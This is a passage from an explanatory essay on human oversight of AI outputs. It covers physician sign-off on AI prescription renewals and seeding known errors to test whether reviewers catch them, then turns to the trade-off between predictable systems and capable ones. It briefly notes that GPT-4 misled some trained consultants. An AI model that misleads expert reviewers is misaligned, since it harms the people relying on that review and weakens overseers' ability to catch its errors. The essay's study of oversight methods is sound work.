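Software can avoid some of this by assigning outputs to reviewers instead of giving advice. In the first stage of the acne pilot, patients don't get a prescription until a physician has approved it, so physicians can't skip a case. But they can still approve one without reading it carefully. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew a prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The recommendations may have been mostly right, or the physicians,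 who were Doctronic's own, may have been inclined to agree. The state has since begun an independent review.

One way to tell the difference is to slip some known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss 4 out of 10, they will catch only about 18 of the 30 errors in the flagged outputs, and the estimate for the unflagged outputs will also be too low.

### Building systems that fail predictably

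Developers could instead try to build systems whose failures people can anticipate without help. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) attribute part of the mismatch to differences in how people and machines apply what they have learned to new cases. People can learn a concept from a few examples, often by understanding cause and effect. Statistical systems such as language models mostly learn correlations from huge amounts of data, and perform poorly on cases unlike those in that data.

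Systems that follow explicit rules are easier to understand, but they work only in limited settings. Systems that compare new cases with stored examples can cope better with change if they represent the cases well. Ilievski and colleagues see promise in combining methods, and argue that a system's results need to match human concepts but its process does not.

However, a simpler design doesn't guarantee that people will expect a system's errors. Dewey, the parenting chatbot, was simple but still made mistakes that few parents would expect. Ilievski and colleagues also say that experts can easily catch a language model's factual errors. That seems too optimistic, given that GPT-4 misled some trained consultants.

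Making a system more predictable usually makes it less capable. Ilievski and colleagues note that neural networks displaced rule-based systems because they performed better as datasets grew, so going back to rules would lose some of that performance. Nolla's system is easier to oversee because it does less, and patients with severe acne have to go elsewhere. Gemini 4 Argon's answers are rarely wrong on AA-Omniscience, but it gives fewer right answers than Claude Opus 5.5.

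Developers might give up less by removing a system's unexpected weaknesses than by limiting what it does. But Morris and colleagues suggest that those weaknesses may make a system safer in one respect, because a system that can't do everything still depends on people for the rest. A system with fewer weaknesses would be easier to predict, but it might also be better at acting without help.

Better predictors can also let a system limit its errors while withholding fewer correct answers. Xiao and colleagues had systems withhold answers that were likely to be wrong, so that no more than 5% of the answers they gave were errors. At that error rate, using the trained predictor instead of Llama 3 70B's own confidence let the system answer 30% more of the questions.
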